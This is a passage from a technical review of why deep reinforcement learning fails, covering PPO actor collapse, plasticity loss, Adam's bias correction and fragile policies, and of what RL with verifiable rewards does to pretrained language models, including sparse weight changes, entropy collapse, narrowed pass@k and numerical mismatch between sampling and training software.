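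The critic was also less accurate than it appeared from its training loss. On held-out data from a two-legged walker, its predictions were close to its training targets but differed from the actual returns by about 50%. The targets contain the old critic's estimates, so a new critic can match them closely even when they are wrong. A baseline fitted to the true values reduced the gradient noise much more than the learned critic did. Even so, the learned critic was very useful, since agents with no baseline earned little more than a tenth as much reward.

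Small details of the code complicate comparisons between algorithms. *Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) reports that Engstrom and colleagues found in 2020 that hyperparameters and implementation tricks could explain much of PPO's performance. In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, for example, the PPO agents rescaled rewards and limited extreme rewards and observations, while the TRPO agents did none of this. A difference in score between the two therefore can't be credited to clipping alone.

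One such detail is the small constant that Adam adds to the denominator of its step. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues note in *Adam on Local Time* (2024) that RL code commonly sets it to $10^{-5}$ instead of the usual $10^{-8}$, and that the original PPO paper does not mention this. If a weight's gradient has settled at $10^{-6}$, the larger constant makes Adam's steps about eleven times smaller. It also dampens Adam's reaction when a change of target suddenly makes the gradient large.

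### When the policy's features collapse

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest evidence that policy networks have problems of their own, in *No Representation, No Trust*. They trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots, with separate networks for the actor and the critic. They increased the number of passes over each batch to strengthen the effects of changing data, much as others had raised the replay ratio.

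In every task, the inputs to the units in the actor's last hidden layer grew larger during training. The rank of that layer's features eventually fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot settings (four robots, each with two types of unit). Scores collapsed in three games and on three robots. The collapse came sooner with more passes, but it also happened with fewer passes when training lasted long enough.

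A collapsed policy still chooses varied actions, so a simple measure of its randomness looks normal. But it uses the same nearly uniform probabilities in every state, because all the units in its last hidden layer have died and only the constant terms remain in the output. Moalla and colleagues also found that the actor became much worse at fitting new targets around the time of the collapse, which helps explain why it did not recover.

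Clipping is meant to prevent such drastic changes, but it can fail as units die. The features of different states become more alike, so an update on one state also changes the policy in others, as in the corridor with one weight. Near the collapse, ratios that should have stopped at about $1-\varepsilon$ fell far below it. But while the features were still varied, their quality had no clear relation to how far the ratios went past the limits. The failure of clipping may therefore speed up the final collapse without having started the decline.

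To intervene on the features directly, Moalla and colleagues penalised changes in the inputs to the last hidden layer, $z_\theta(s)$, while the agent trained on a batch:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t \|z_\theta(s_t) - z_{\text{old}}(s_t)\|^2\Big].$$

On *Phoenix* and *NameThisGame*, the penalty kept more units alive, brought the ratios closer to their limits and prevented the collapse in scores. This is good evidence that the features matter, but the penalty also slows changes in the policy, as CHAIN's penalty on churn does, and that could explain part of the benefit.

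The timing suggests that the critic is not usually the cause. On *Phoenix*, the actor collapsed while the critic's features still had high rank, and in most tasks the critic's rank fell substantially only after the scores had dropped. This does not rule the critic out, because a critic with high-rank features can still give wrong advantages. In *Gravitar*, where rewards are rare, the critic collapsed first. Sharing hidden layers between the actor and critic then damaged the actor too, although sharing helped in games with frequent rewards. When Moalla and colleagues randomly hid 90% of the rewards in *Phoenix*, sharing became harmful there as well.

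### Plasticity loss with on-policy data

The changes in those experiments came from the agents' own learning, but Juliani and Ash (2024) imposed changes from outside in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their PPO agent collected jewels in 100 small mazes at a time, for ten rounds. Between rounds, they shuffled the input pixels, replaced the mazes with new ones, or added new mazes to the old. They compared a network that kept its weights with one re-initialised before every round.

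When the pixels were shuffled or the mazes replaced, the network that kept its weights became worse at learning the current mazes. The replacement mazes came from the same distribution as the old ones, so the decline did not require an artificial change such as shuffling pixels. When mazes were added instead, earlier training helped the network on the mazes it was practising, but it did worse than the re-initialised network on mazes it had not seen.

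Several remedies from off-policy research did not carry over.

| Remedy | Result in the mazes |
|---|---|
| Re-initialising the last layer | Failed under all three changes |
| Plasticity injection, which freezes the last layer and adds a trainable one | Worse than no remedy under all three |
| CReLU, an activation that keeps a gradient for every unit | Worked for replaced and added mazes, but not shuffled pixels |
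| ReDo, which re-initialises dormant units | Some benefit, but worse than no remedy with added mazes |
| Layer normalisation | Fixed learning on training mazes, but was unreliable on unseen ones |
| Pulling weights toward their initial values | Helped under all three changes |
| Shrinking all weights and adding noise | Helped under all three changes |

The last two remedies act on the whole network and limit how far its weights grow. This agrees with Juliani and Ash's further finding that larger weights and more dead units went with worse performance. When they put five measures into one regression, weight size still predicted training performance but the number of dead units did not. Dead units may therefore result partly from weight growth, though a correlation across remedies can't establish that.

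In the October 2026 preprint *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues study PPO agents that draw actions from a normal distribution, and report that its standard deviation affects plasticity loss. One possible explanation is the way the standard deviation affects the probability ratio in PPO's objective. If the mean moves up by 0.1, the ratio for an action one standard deviation above the old mean becomes 1.10 when the standard deviation is 1, which is within the usual limit, but 1.65 when the standard deviation is 0.1. As the standard deviation shrinks, the same change in the network's output therefore has a much larger effect on the objective.

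### Why Adam's step count matters

Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. The first average mostly reflects roughly the last ten steps, and the second the last thousand. Both start at zero, so Adam divides them by $1-0.9^t$ and $1-0.999^t$ at step $t$ to make up for the missing history. Because $t$ counts from the start of training, this correction soon has almost no effect.

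That is fine for a fixed problem, but PPO's objective changes with every batch and DQN's with every copy of the target network. Ellis and colleagues considered a gradient that has been constant for a long time and then becomes $k$ times larger. On the $n$th step after the change, the size of Adam's update, relative to its normal size, is

$$\frac{0.9^n + k(1-0.9^n)}{\sqrt{0.999^n + k^2(1-0.999^n)}}.$$

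For a very large $k$, the first step is 3.2 times the normal size, and the steps grow to about 6.6 times the normal size after a dozen updates, because the average of squared gradients adjusts too slowly.

Their remedy, Adam-Rel, resets $t$ to zero whenever the objective changes but keeps both running averages. With PPO on 55 Atari games, it beat ordinary Adam on 33, and the score at the 75th percentile rose from 220% to 338% of human level. With DQN on a ten-game benchmark, the score rose from 28.8% to 65.7%. Resetting the averages as well did worse than ordinary Adam in both cases. Keeping the averages of old gradients therefore helped, which counts against the idea that old gradients mainly push the network in outdated directions.

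Preventing oversized steps probably doesn't explain these gains. In PPO runs on Craftax, a survival game, the overall gradient grew by only about 29% after each change under ordinary Adam. For $k = 1.29$, the formula gives steps at most 27% too large, although the gradients for individual weights may have grown more. Adam-Rel also shrinks steps when the gradient doesn't change. The first step after a reset is then 0.32 times the normal size, and the tenth is 0.15 times. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles lowering the learning rate within each batch. In the DQN experiments, they tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so a lower average rate probably doesn't explain the gains there, but the changing step size still could.

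### Cliffs and noisy neighbourhoods

Even a correct gradient is useful only if the return changes smoothly with the weights. Sullivan and colleagues mapped parts of the return surface, which is the return plotted against the weights, for 27 common tasks. They estimated the gradient from a million steps of experience and measured the return at points along it. In almost every task they occasionally found cliffs, where the return stays level or rises for a short distance and then drops sharply.

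Sullivan and colleagues then selected 12 saved policies near cliffs and 12 others, and trained each for 2,048 steps. A2C, an actor-critic algorithm without clipping, lost reward near cliffs under all eight settings they tried. In one setting it lost 7.0% near cliffs and gained 4.4% elsewhere. PPO's reward barely changed near cliffs, but it also barely changed elsewhere, by 0.4% at most. They take the result near cliffs as support for the idea that clipping keeps PPO from falling off, but an algorithm that hardly changes the policy will avoid cliffs with or without clipping.

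Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured how much a single update can change a policy's return. They took 600 policies for a four-legged robot from training runs of PPO, TD3 and SAC, applied 1,000 different updates to each, always starting from the original policy, and measured the return after each update. They removed all randomness from the policy and the simulator, so any difference came from the update. For some policies, up to about 10% of updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. Other policies with the same average return were much more stable.

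When Rahn and colleagues compared good and bad updates to the same TD3 policy, the failures were sudden. The two robots usually collected reward at almost the same rate until one stumbled. A two-legged walker then fell and ended its episode, while a running robot got stuck in a position that earned little. Small differences can build up because each action affects the next state. If a gait amplifies a disturbance by 1% per step, the disturbance grows about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) similarly attributes a rough optimization surface to long episodes, and adds that ending an episode when the robot falls creates further discontinuities.

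This seems to conflict with Ilyas and colleagues, who found a fairly smooth surface on the humanoid once they averaged enough episodes. The results probably differ because they averaged over random behaviour, whereas Rahn and colleagues tested one deterministic episode at a time. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) reports that more random policies have smoother surfaces. It also found optimisation difficult in a grid world with exact gradients, so reducing noise in the estimates would not solve everything. According to *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024), however, smoothing also moves the objective further from the original problem, so a policy can do well on the smoothed objective and still be fragile once the randomness is gone.

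Stable policies are often close to unstable ones. Rahn and colleagues interpolated linearly between the weights of two policies from the same TD3 run and rarely found a region of low return, even when at least 100,000 updates separated the policies. Such regions were common between policies from different runs. Rahn and colleagues also made policies more stable in 40 gradient steps by rejecting updates that worsened the low end of the range of returns. Checking each update takes many simulated episodes, so *Moments Matter* (2026) proposes an indicator of instability that takes less computation.

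Rahn and colleagues also tested whether RL training causes the fragility. They trained new networks to imitate TD3 policies, using fixed recordings of states labelled with the TD3 policy's actions. This is ordinary supervised learning, without rewards or bootstrapping. Even so, a single further update was about as likely to cause a failure in the copies as in the originals. Some of this fragility may come from imitating unstable gaits. The correlation between the failure rates of copies and originals was 0.98 on the running robot, but only 0.22 on the two-legged walker.

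### Which failures need bootstrapping

Runaway value estimates are the clearest case of a failure that requires bootstrapping. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, PPO's value estimates were off by about half, which is a large error but far smaller than the errors DQN and SAC can produce when their estimates keep growing. PPO trains on mostly fresh data and uses longer returns. Both limit such growth, so comparing PPO with DQN and SAC does not show how much each contributes.

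Clipping can fail without bootstrapping, since the corridor example contains only fixed advantages and a shared weight. Adam's oversized steps require only a change in the objective, which can come from a new batch of experience or a new target network. Fragile policies do not require bootstrapping either, and they may not be specific to deep RL. In the imitation experiment, they also appeared in networks trained on fixed labels, so they fail one of the conditions for a problem caused by combining deep learning with reinforcement learning. They seem to come mainly from using a network to control a body over many steps.

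The cause of representation collapse is harder to identify. Collapse appears in actors that never learn from their own value estimates, often before the critic deteriorates, which favours the explanation based on changing targets. But the actors' advantages still came from critics that bootstrapped. Repeating the experiments with $\lambda = 1$ would remove the bootstrapped estimates from the critic's targets without changing the network, the number of passes or the data collection. If the actors' representations still collapsed at the same rate, bootstrapping could not be the cause.

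## What reinforcement learning does to a pretrained language model

PPO and related algorithms also train language models, but under very different conditions. A robot controller starts with random weights and may need millions of updates. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of text, can often solve some of the problems it will practise on, and may go through only a few hundred or a few thousand small updates. Deep RL's failures should therefore fade here if they come from training a network from scratch, but persist if they come from learning on data the network generates itself.

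Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the simplest case to study. The model reads a problem and writes an answer, and a program checks it, for instance by comparing the final number with a known solution or by running code against tests. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. RLVR doesn't need a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer, so the model can't exploit such a network's mistakes, though it can still exploit flaws in the checker.

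### One group of four answers

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for RLVR, works like PPO without a critic. In the version that Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, describe, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward $R_i$ compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

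where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation.

Suppose the model gives four answers to 17 × 24: 408, 398, 418 and 428. Only 408 is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433 = 1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.58$. Training raises the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in the right answer and its working, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the wrong answers. PPO's clipping limits both changes. If all four answers had been right, or all wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

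GRPO never estimates the value of a half-finished answer, so it doesn't bootstrap and has no value estimates that could diverge. The deadly triad therefore can't explain any problems in GRPO training. The other two explanations still apply, because the model generates its own training data and the advantages change as its answers change.

### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after RL and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, left 6% to 15% unchanged. The RL changes were spread evenly over nearly all parts of the network, but the layer-normalisation weights hardly changed.

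An update that changes few of a matrix's entries can still have high rank. If every diagonal entry of a thousand-by-thousand matrix changes and nothing else does, only 0.1% of the entries change, but the update has full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the average rank of the sparse updates was above 99% of the maximum.

They also repeated the training, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. With PRIME, an on-policy algorithm that also rewards intermediate steps, 90.5% of the weights ended up the same as in the full run. The restricted model scored 72.2% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and the model from the full run scored 69.8%.

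However, these figures depend on what counts as unchanged. Language models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with less than three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.00005 is lost in rounding. Near 0.0002, they are only about 0.000001 apart, so the format can record a change of 0.000005. Mukherjee and colleagues treated differences of up to 0.00001 as no change, which hides real changes to small weights.

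*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical. By this measure, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. RL still left more weights unchanged, but for some models the gap was smaller than under the older tolerance, which ignores very small changes. For the maths model DeepScaleR, the stricter measure gave 53.8% unchanged, while *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) got 77.4% using the older tolerance.

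Sparse changes are typical of RL but not a reliable sign of it. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, one supervised maths model kept 60.4% of its weights unchanged, while a model trained with GPG, another RL algorithm, kept 46.5%.

### Training on the model's own answers

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparse changes to training on data that resemble what the model would write anyway. They compared supervised and RL methods with and without such data. The table includes DPO, which learns from recorded pairs of better and worse answers.

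| Training method | Data close to the model's own answers | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the model's own correct answers | Yes | 91.2% |
| The same, with new answers collected repeatedly | Yes | 69.4% |
| Supervised, on other answers | No | 6.8% |
| DPO, after supervised training on similar data | Yes | 81.4% |
| DPO, without that preparation | No | 7.7% |

The source of the data predicts the result much better than the type of loss does. In a GRPO run, removing the explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model made almost no difference, as 68.8% of weights were unchanged without the penalty and 69.8% with it.

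There is a simple reason why a model's own answers should change it less. For any policy $\pi_\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] = 0.$$

If a model trained on all its own answers without regard to reward, the updates would cancel on average. When training uses reward, only the difference between rewarded and unrewarded answers contributes to the average update. Updates from someone else's answers don't cancel this way, and those answers also contain many choices of wording unrelated to correctness.

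The comparison is not fully controlled, because the rows come from different models and training recipes. A lower learning rate could also keep more changes below the rounding threshold. When Zhu and colleagues tested this by raising the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared. They also report that it mostly disappeared when Shenfeld and colleagues stored weights in the more precise float32 format. RL seems to change most weights by amounts too small to register in bfloat16.

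### The three-gate account

Zhu and colleagues offer a fuller explanation with three parts, which they call gates. One is that each on-policy update changes the model's answers only a little. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between two sets of probabilities. For a small weight change $\Delta$,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F \Delta,$$

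where the Fisher matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the model's probabilities are to changes in each direction.

Another part of the account is model geometry, which affects where such an update can go. Suppose the KL limit is 0.005 and the model's sensitivity to weight changes is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. The weights can move by 0.01 in the sensitive direction and by 0.1 in the other. Zhu and colleagues argue that pretraining creates strong differences of this kind, which steer RL away from the directions to which the existing model is most sensitive. The remaining part is numerical precision. Rounding to bfloat16 hides the smallest weight changes, which makes the pattern of updates look sparse.

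Several observations suggest that the starting model biases how RL changes its weights. In five RL runs from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, with different data and algorithms, the sets of changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict. In one block of layers, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. The singular values of the weight matrices also stayed nearly the same under RL, while supervised fine-tuning altered them noticeably. Some of that difference may reflect the size of the updates, since any small change to a matrix moves its singular values only slightly.

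Zhu and colleagues tested this more directly by rotating or rearranging the weights in two layers of a 4B model without changing what the model computed. After RL, the weights that had changed in those layers overlapped with those changed in an ordinary run no more than expected by chance, while the overlap in other layers stayed high. The starting weights evidently determine where changes appear. But rotating a layer also changes which weights are small, and small updates are less likely to be rounded away when the weights are small, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sensitivity from the effect of rounding.

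The training experiments avoid some of this ambiguity. They used "principal weights", the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each matrix, as a proxy for the most sensitive parts of the network. Training only the top half of these slowed learning and reduced accuracy. Training the other weights, together with small principal ones, closely followed the full run while using about 70% of the parameters.

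Experiments with low-rank adapters gave a related result. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. PiSSA starts those matrices from the largest singular directions of the original weights. Zhu and colleagues found that PiSSA had no clear advantage in RL and often collapsed at high learning rates. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *GeoRA*, also saw it collapse late in a run with an aggressive learning rate. These failures fit the geometry account because a step of a given size has more effect along the largest singular directions, but they may only mean that PiSSA needs smaller steps.

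### Random subnetworks and merged models

Adewuyi and colleagues tested whether RL depends on a special set of weights by training a random 1% of the weights in models of 0.5B and 1.5B parameters and freezing the rest. Nearly all of the 20 random subsets they tried per task matched or beat full training on mathematics or on sorting names, although any two subsets shared almost no weights. Performance fell sharply only when they trained about 0.01% of the weights or fewer.

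The learning rate helps explain this. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\alpha$, so one step improves the objective by about $\alpha\sum_i |g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for weight $i$. Adewuyi and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times higher for the 1% than for the full model. If gradients are similar in size throughout the network, steps 100 times larger on 1% of the weights improve the objective by about as much as normal steps on all of them.

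These results are compatible with the stable pattern in full training, since RL may favour certain weights when all of them can change and still succeed when only others can. But the results count against the idea that a pretrained model contains one subnetwork that is necessary for RL. The evidence is limited to small models and runs of 100 to 150 steps, and the restricted models collapsed more often.

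Merging separately trained models tests whether their changes are compatible. Wu and colleagues averaged the weights of two supervised 7B models that scored 86.8% and 86.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the merged model scored 94.2%. Two RLVR models scored 87.3% and 90.8%, but merging them gave a model that scored 82.4%, below the 86.0% scored by the model both had started from.

Wu and colleagues attribute the damage from averaging to updates that point in nearly perpendicular directions. That alone should not be harmful, because averaging two small perpendicular updates would keep half of each. Opposing changes could do more damage. In this pair, 11.5% of the weights changed in both runs, and almost half of those moved in opposite directions, about as often as chance would predict. But for a maths model and a coding model with 1.5B parameters, only a tenth of the shared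 changes were in opposite directions, and averaging the models still cut the HumanEval coding score from the coding model's 36.6% to 15.2%.

Part of the drop in scores may also come from how merged models present their answers. The coding model scored 57.3% on MATH but only 4.8% on the easier GSM8K, so the scoring program probably failed to recognise many of its answers. The merging results are good evidence that averaging easily damages RLVR models, but weaker evidence about how those models reason.

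### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Training on a new task usually damages some older abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal reported in *RL's Razor* (2025) that RL preserved these abilities better than supervised fine-tuning when both reached similar performance on the new task. The KL divergence between the trained and starting models, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot.

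An example shows why RL tends to keep that divergence low. Suppose a model answers a problem in style A 60% of the time, in style B 30% and in style C 10%, and only B and C lead to correct answers. Keeping the model's own correct answers in their original proportions gives B 75% and C 25%. The divergence from the starting model is $\ln(1/0.4) = 0.92$, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If the model instead learns to copy a human teacher who writes every example in style C, it is also always right, but its divergence is $\ln(1/0.1) = 2.30$.

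RL starts from answers the model already gives, though it may not find the solution closest to the original model, especially after many updates. With the right data, supervised training can stay even closer. Shenfeld and colleagues constructed labels that solved a small image task with the least possible divergence from the original model, and a network trained on them forgot less than one trained by RL. This agrees with the finding that supervised training on a model's own answers changes few weights. In both cases, the distribution of the training data matters more than the use of rewards.

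### Entropy collapse

A model that moves toward its own best answers also becomes less varied, which shows up as lower entropy. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with 0.2, its entropy is 0.50. Rewarding the common answer until its probability reaches 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33, whereas raising the rare answer's probability to 0.3 increases the entropy to 0.61. RL therefore reduces entropy when it mostly rewards answers the model already favours.

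Cui and colleagues studied this decline in 2025 in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. In runs without measures to preserve entropy, they fitted the relation

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

between performance $R$ and entropy $H$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and data. When entropy reaches zero, the predicted ceiling is $b-a$. Suppose $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.7$ and entropy starts at 0.6. Performance rises from 0.34 toward a ceiling of 0.50, and 87% of that gain has arrived by the time entropy falls to 0.1. Further training can then achieve little unless it restores some variety.

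The remedies restrict updates on the tokens that contribute most to the fall in randomness, which have both high probability and high advantage. This is more selective than rewarding randomness on every token.

The formula helps predict a run, but it does not show that losing entropy improves performance, since both change as training proceeds. Entropy can also fall without much benefit, because a model can become just as certain of a wrong answer. The ceiling therefore applies to one training method and one starting model, and a method that keeps entropy up may exceed it.

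### Whether RLVR narrows the set of solvable problems

A model can become more accurate on one attempt while losing the ability to solve some problems at all. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 26%, and its average pass@256 is over 99%. If RL changes the two solve rates to 95% and 0.2%, average pass@1 rises to 48%, but average pass@256 falls to 70%.

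Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with RLVR beat their base models on pass@$k$ when $k$ was small but often lost when it was large. They concluded that RLVR mostly makes the base model's existing solutions easier to sample. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) tracked pass@$k$ during training. Average pass@1 over four mathematics tests rose steadily, while pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling.

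Nguyen and colleagues connect this with ray interference, in which skills compete for shared weights and the better one collects more useful data. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$ on answer $y$ to problem $x$, the log-probability of answer $y'$ to problem $x'$ changes by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y'|x') \approx \eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y'|x').$$

The inner product of the gradients of two answers' log-probabilities is the gradient kernel applied to log-probabilities. If it is negative, making one correct answer more likely makes the other less likely. Nguyen and colleagues sampled answers from the base model and found that RL increasingly lowered the probability of the base model's correct answers to other problems. Across pairs of saved models, larger decreases in this probability went with larger drops in pass@128.

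GRPO changes the dynamics of the two-room robot problem but doesn't remove them. For a skill with success rate $p$, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes REINFORCE's factor of $p(1-p)$ to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The new factor is ten times larger at $p=0.01$, but this calculation assumes large groups. With four answers per problem, 96% of groups contain no correct answer when $p=0.01$, and the model learns nothing from them.

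The likelihood measurements also have a more benign explanation. When a model learns a better method, its old correct solutions become less likely, even if the problem has become easier for it. The fall in pass@256 is therefore the more important evidence, but it is imperfect on AIME, one of the competitions used. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing uniformly would find the answer within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Part of a base model's advantage at large $k$ may therefore come from varied guessing instead of sound reasoning.

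To protect coverage, Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems whose correct answers were unlikely under the base model, and added a penalty for losing earlier behaviour. On a 1.5B model, pass@k at large $k$ improved during training with this method but fell with GRPO. This supports their diagnosis, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the problem selection from that of the penalty.

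Liu and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about RLVR in the 2025 paper *ProRL*. They trained a 1.5B model for over 3,000 steps on mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They also limited its KL divergence from a reference model, which they periodically replaced with a newer copy of the model being trained. The trained model beat its base model over a wide range of $k$, including on some tasks that the base model failed in every attempt.

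More training alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because coverage got worse as training continued in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. Task variety and control of divergence are more likely explanations. The choice of test also matters, since a base model has little coverage to lose on an unfamiliar logic puzzle but a lot on the competition mathematics it saw during pretraining. RLVR can narrow the range of problems a model solves, but the results from prolonged training cast doubt on whether it always does.

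### Too much supervised fine-tuning before RL

Many models go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before RL. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether SFT can leave a model less able to improve during RL. They trained one copy of a 4B model for 2 passes over a set of mathematics data and another copy for 32 passes, then gave both the same GRPO training.

| Measure | 2 passes | 32 passes |
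|---|---|---|
| Entropy before RL | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| MATH-500 score before RL | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| Average on five maths tests after RL | 20.0 | 17.5 |
| Average on three other tests after RL | 14.1 | 12.2 |

The model with more preparation scored slightly higher before RL and lower afterwards, so its supervised score was a poor predictor of how much it could still gain. Its gradients were larger during RL, but its weights changed less.

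Liu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity, which fits their broad definition of plasticity as the ability to improve from rewards. The usual test is narrower and compares how well networks fit new targets. A very confident model is also at a disadvantage because if it writes nearly the same answer eight times, all eight usually get the same reward and there is nothing to learn from. A rare different answer could then cause a sudden large gradient.

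Such bursts could also explain why the weights moved little despite large gradients. If a weight's gradient is nonzero on only one step in a hundred, Adam's average step is roughly a tenth of its usual size, however large the bursts are. Training both models on the same new labelled answers would help distinguish damage to the network from a lack of variety in its data.

To repair the overtrained model, Liu and colleagues averaged its weights with the base model's, then reset the few units that contributed most to its overconfident predictions. After RL, the repaired model averaged 17.5 over all eight tests, compared with 14.9 without the repair and 17.0 for the model trained for 2 passes. With averaging alone, the score was also 17.0, so averaging accounts for most of the recovery. Averaging both moves the weights back toward the base model's and restores variety, so it is unclear which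 of these caused the improvement.

A second experiment used an 8B model as a customer-service agent. More supervised training before RL lowered the model's final score on retail tasks from 78.3 to 70.3 but raised it on airline tasks from 16.1 to 19.9. Too much supervised training can evidently interfere with RL, but the harm varies by task, and 32 passes is extreme.

### When sampling and training software disagree

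RLVR often uses one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute gradients. Even with the same weights, the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, because computers round the result of each addition and the programs may add the same numbers in a different order. The policy that generates the data then differs slightly from the one being trained, so training that looks on-policy is actually off-policy.

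Small differences add up over long answers. Suppose the two programs' log-probabilities differ by independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 per token. Over 10,000 tokens, the total error has a standard deviation of $0.01\sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$, so the ratio between the two probabilities for the whole answer would often be as low as 0.37 or as high as 2.7. PPO's clipping does not correct this if the training program computes both the old and new probabilities, because their ratio starts at exactly 1.

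One remedy is to weight each token by the ratio of its probability in the training program to its probability in the sampling program, with an upper limit $C$:

$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{sample}}(y_t)},\, C\right).$$

In August 2025, Yao and colleagues proposed correcting for the mismatch between the training and sampling programs by weighting each token's contribution to the update by the ratio of its two probabilities, up to a limit. If the training program gives a token a probability of 0.12 and the sampling program gives it 0.10, the weight is 1.2. The limit prevents a few extreme ratios from dominating the update but leaves some bias.

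A more direct remedy is to make the two programs produce exactly the same numbers, as Thinking Machines Lab did in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* in September 2025. Its uncorrected run collapsed partway through training, while a run with importance weights and a run with matching numbers both remained stable. Because the matched run removed only the numerical difference, its stability is good evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse, at least in that setup.

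*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, also from 2025, traced much of the problem to bfloat16. The older FP16 format has three more bits of precision, which makes rounding errors about eight times smaller, though it covers a narrower range of numbers. Switching to FP16 greatly reduced the mismatch and made training more stable. In RLVR, rounding therefore hides small weight changes in stored models and can also make the training data slightly off-policy.

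### Predicting the return on more computation

Small differences in a training recipe can matter more as a run gets longer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a 2025 study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, fitted performance to an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is computation, $R_0$ is the starting performance, $A$ is the eventual ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

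Suppose two recipes both start at 0.2 with $B=1$. The first has a ceiling of 0.6 and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 0.7 and a midpoint of 30,000. The first leads 0.40 to 0.33 after 10,000 GPU-hours, but the second leads 0.58 to 0.56 after 90,000. A short comparison can therefore favour the recipe that does worse in a long run.

The study found that many design choices, such as how to normalise advantages, mainly affected how quickly a run approached its performance ceiling. Others changed the ceiling itself. For example, computing the model's final layer in float32 raised it considerably by bringing the numerical results of the sampling and training programs closer together. The researchers also used the earlier stages of a 100,000 GPU-hour run to predict the rest of it.

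This behaviour is much more regular than deep RL's reputation would suggest. However, the curves describe average success on held-out problems similar to the training problems, so a model could follow its predicted curve closely while its coverage shrank or its other abilities declined. The ceiling is also specific to a particular recipe and starting model, so it is not a general limit on what RL can teach.

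### Which earlier problems recur

Value estimates cannot diverge in GRPO because the algorithm doesn't use any. Language models trained with RL also show little sign of the collapse seen in PPO's Atari actors. RLVR barely changes the singular values of the weight matrices, although that is a different measure from the rank of the network's features. Language models may avoid such damage partly because their RL stage is short. Even prolonged training takes only 3,000 steps, while an Atari agent makes millions of updates.

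Competition between skills is the deep reinforcement learning problem that most clearly recurs in language models. It requires only that skills share weights and that the model learns from its own successes, and both are true of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Loss of plasticity may also recur after extreme supervised fine-tuning, but the evidence so far doesn't distinguish it from a lack of variety in the model's answers.

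Sparse weight changes and reduced forgetting are new findings, but they don't require deep learning and RL together, because supervised training can produce both when its examples are close to what the model already writes. The mismatch between sampling and training software more plausibly depends on RL, because the rounding errors that occur in supervised training don't change which policy produced the data.

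## Which policies training settles on, and how they generalise

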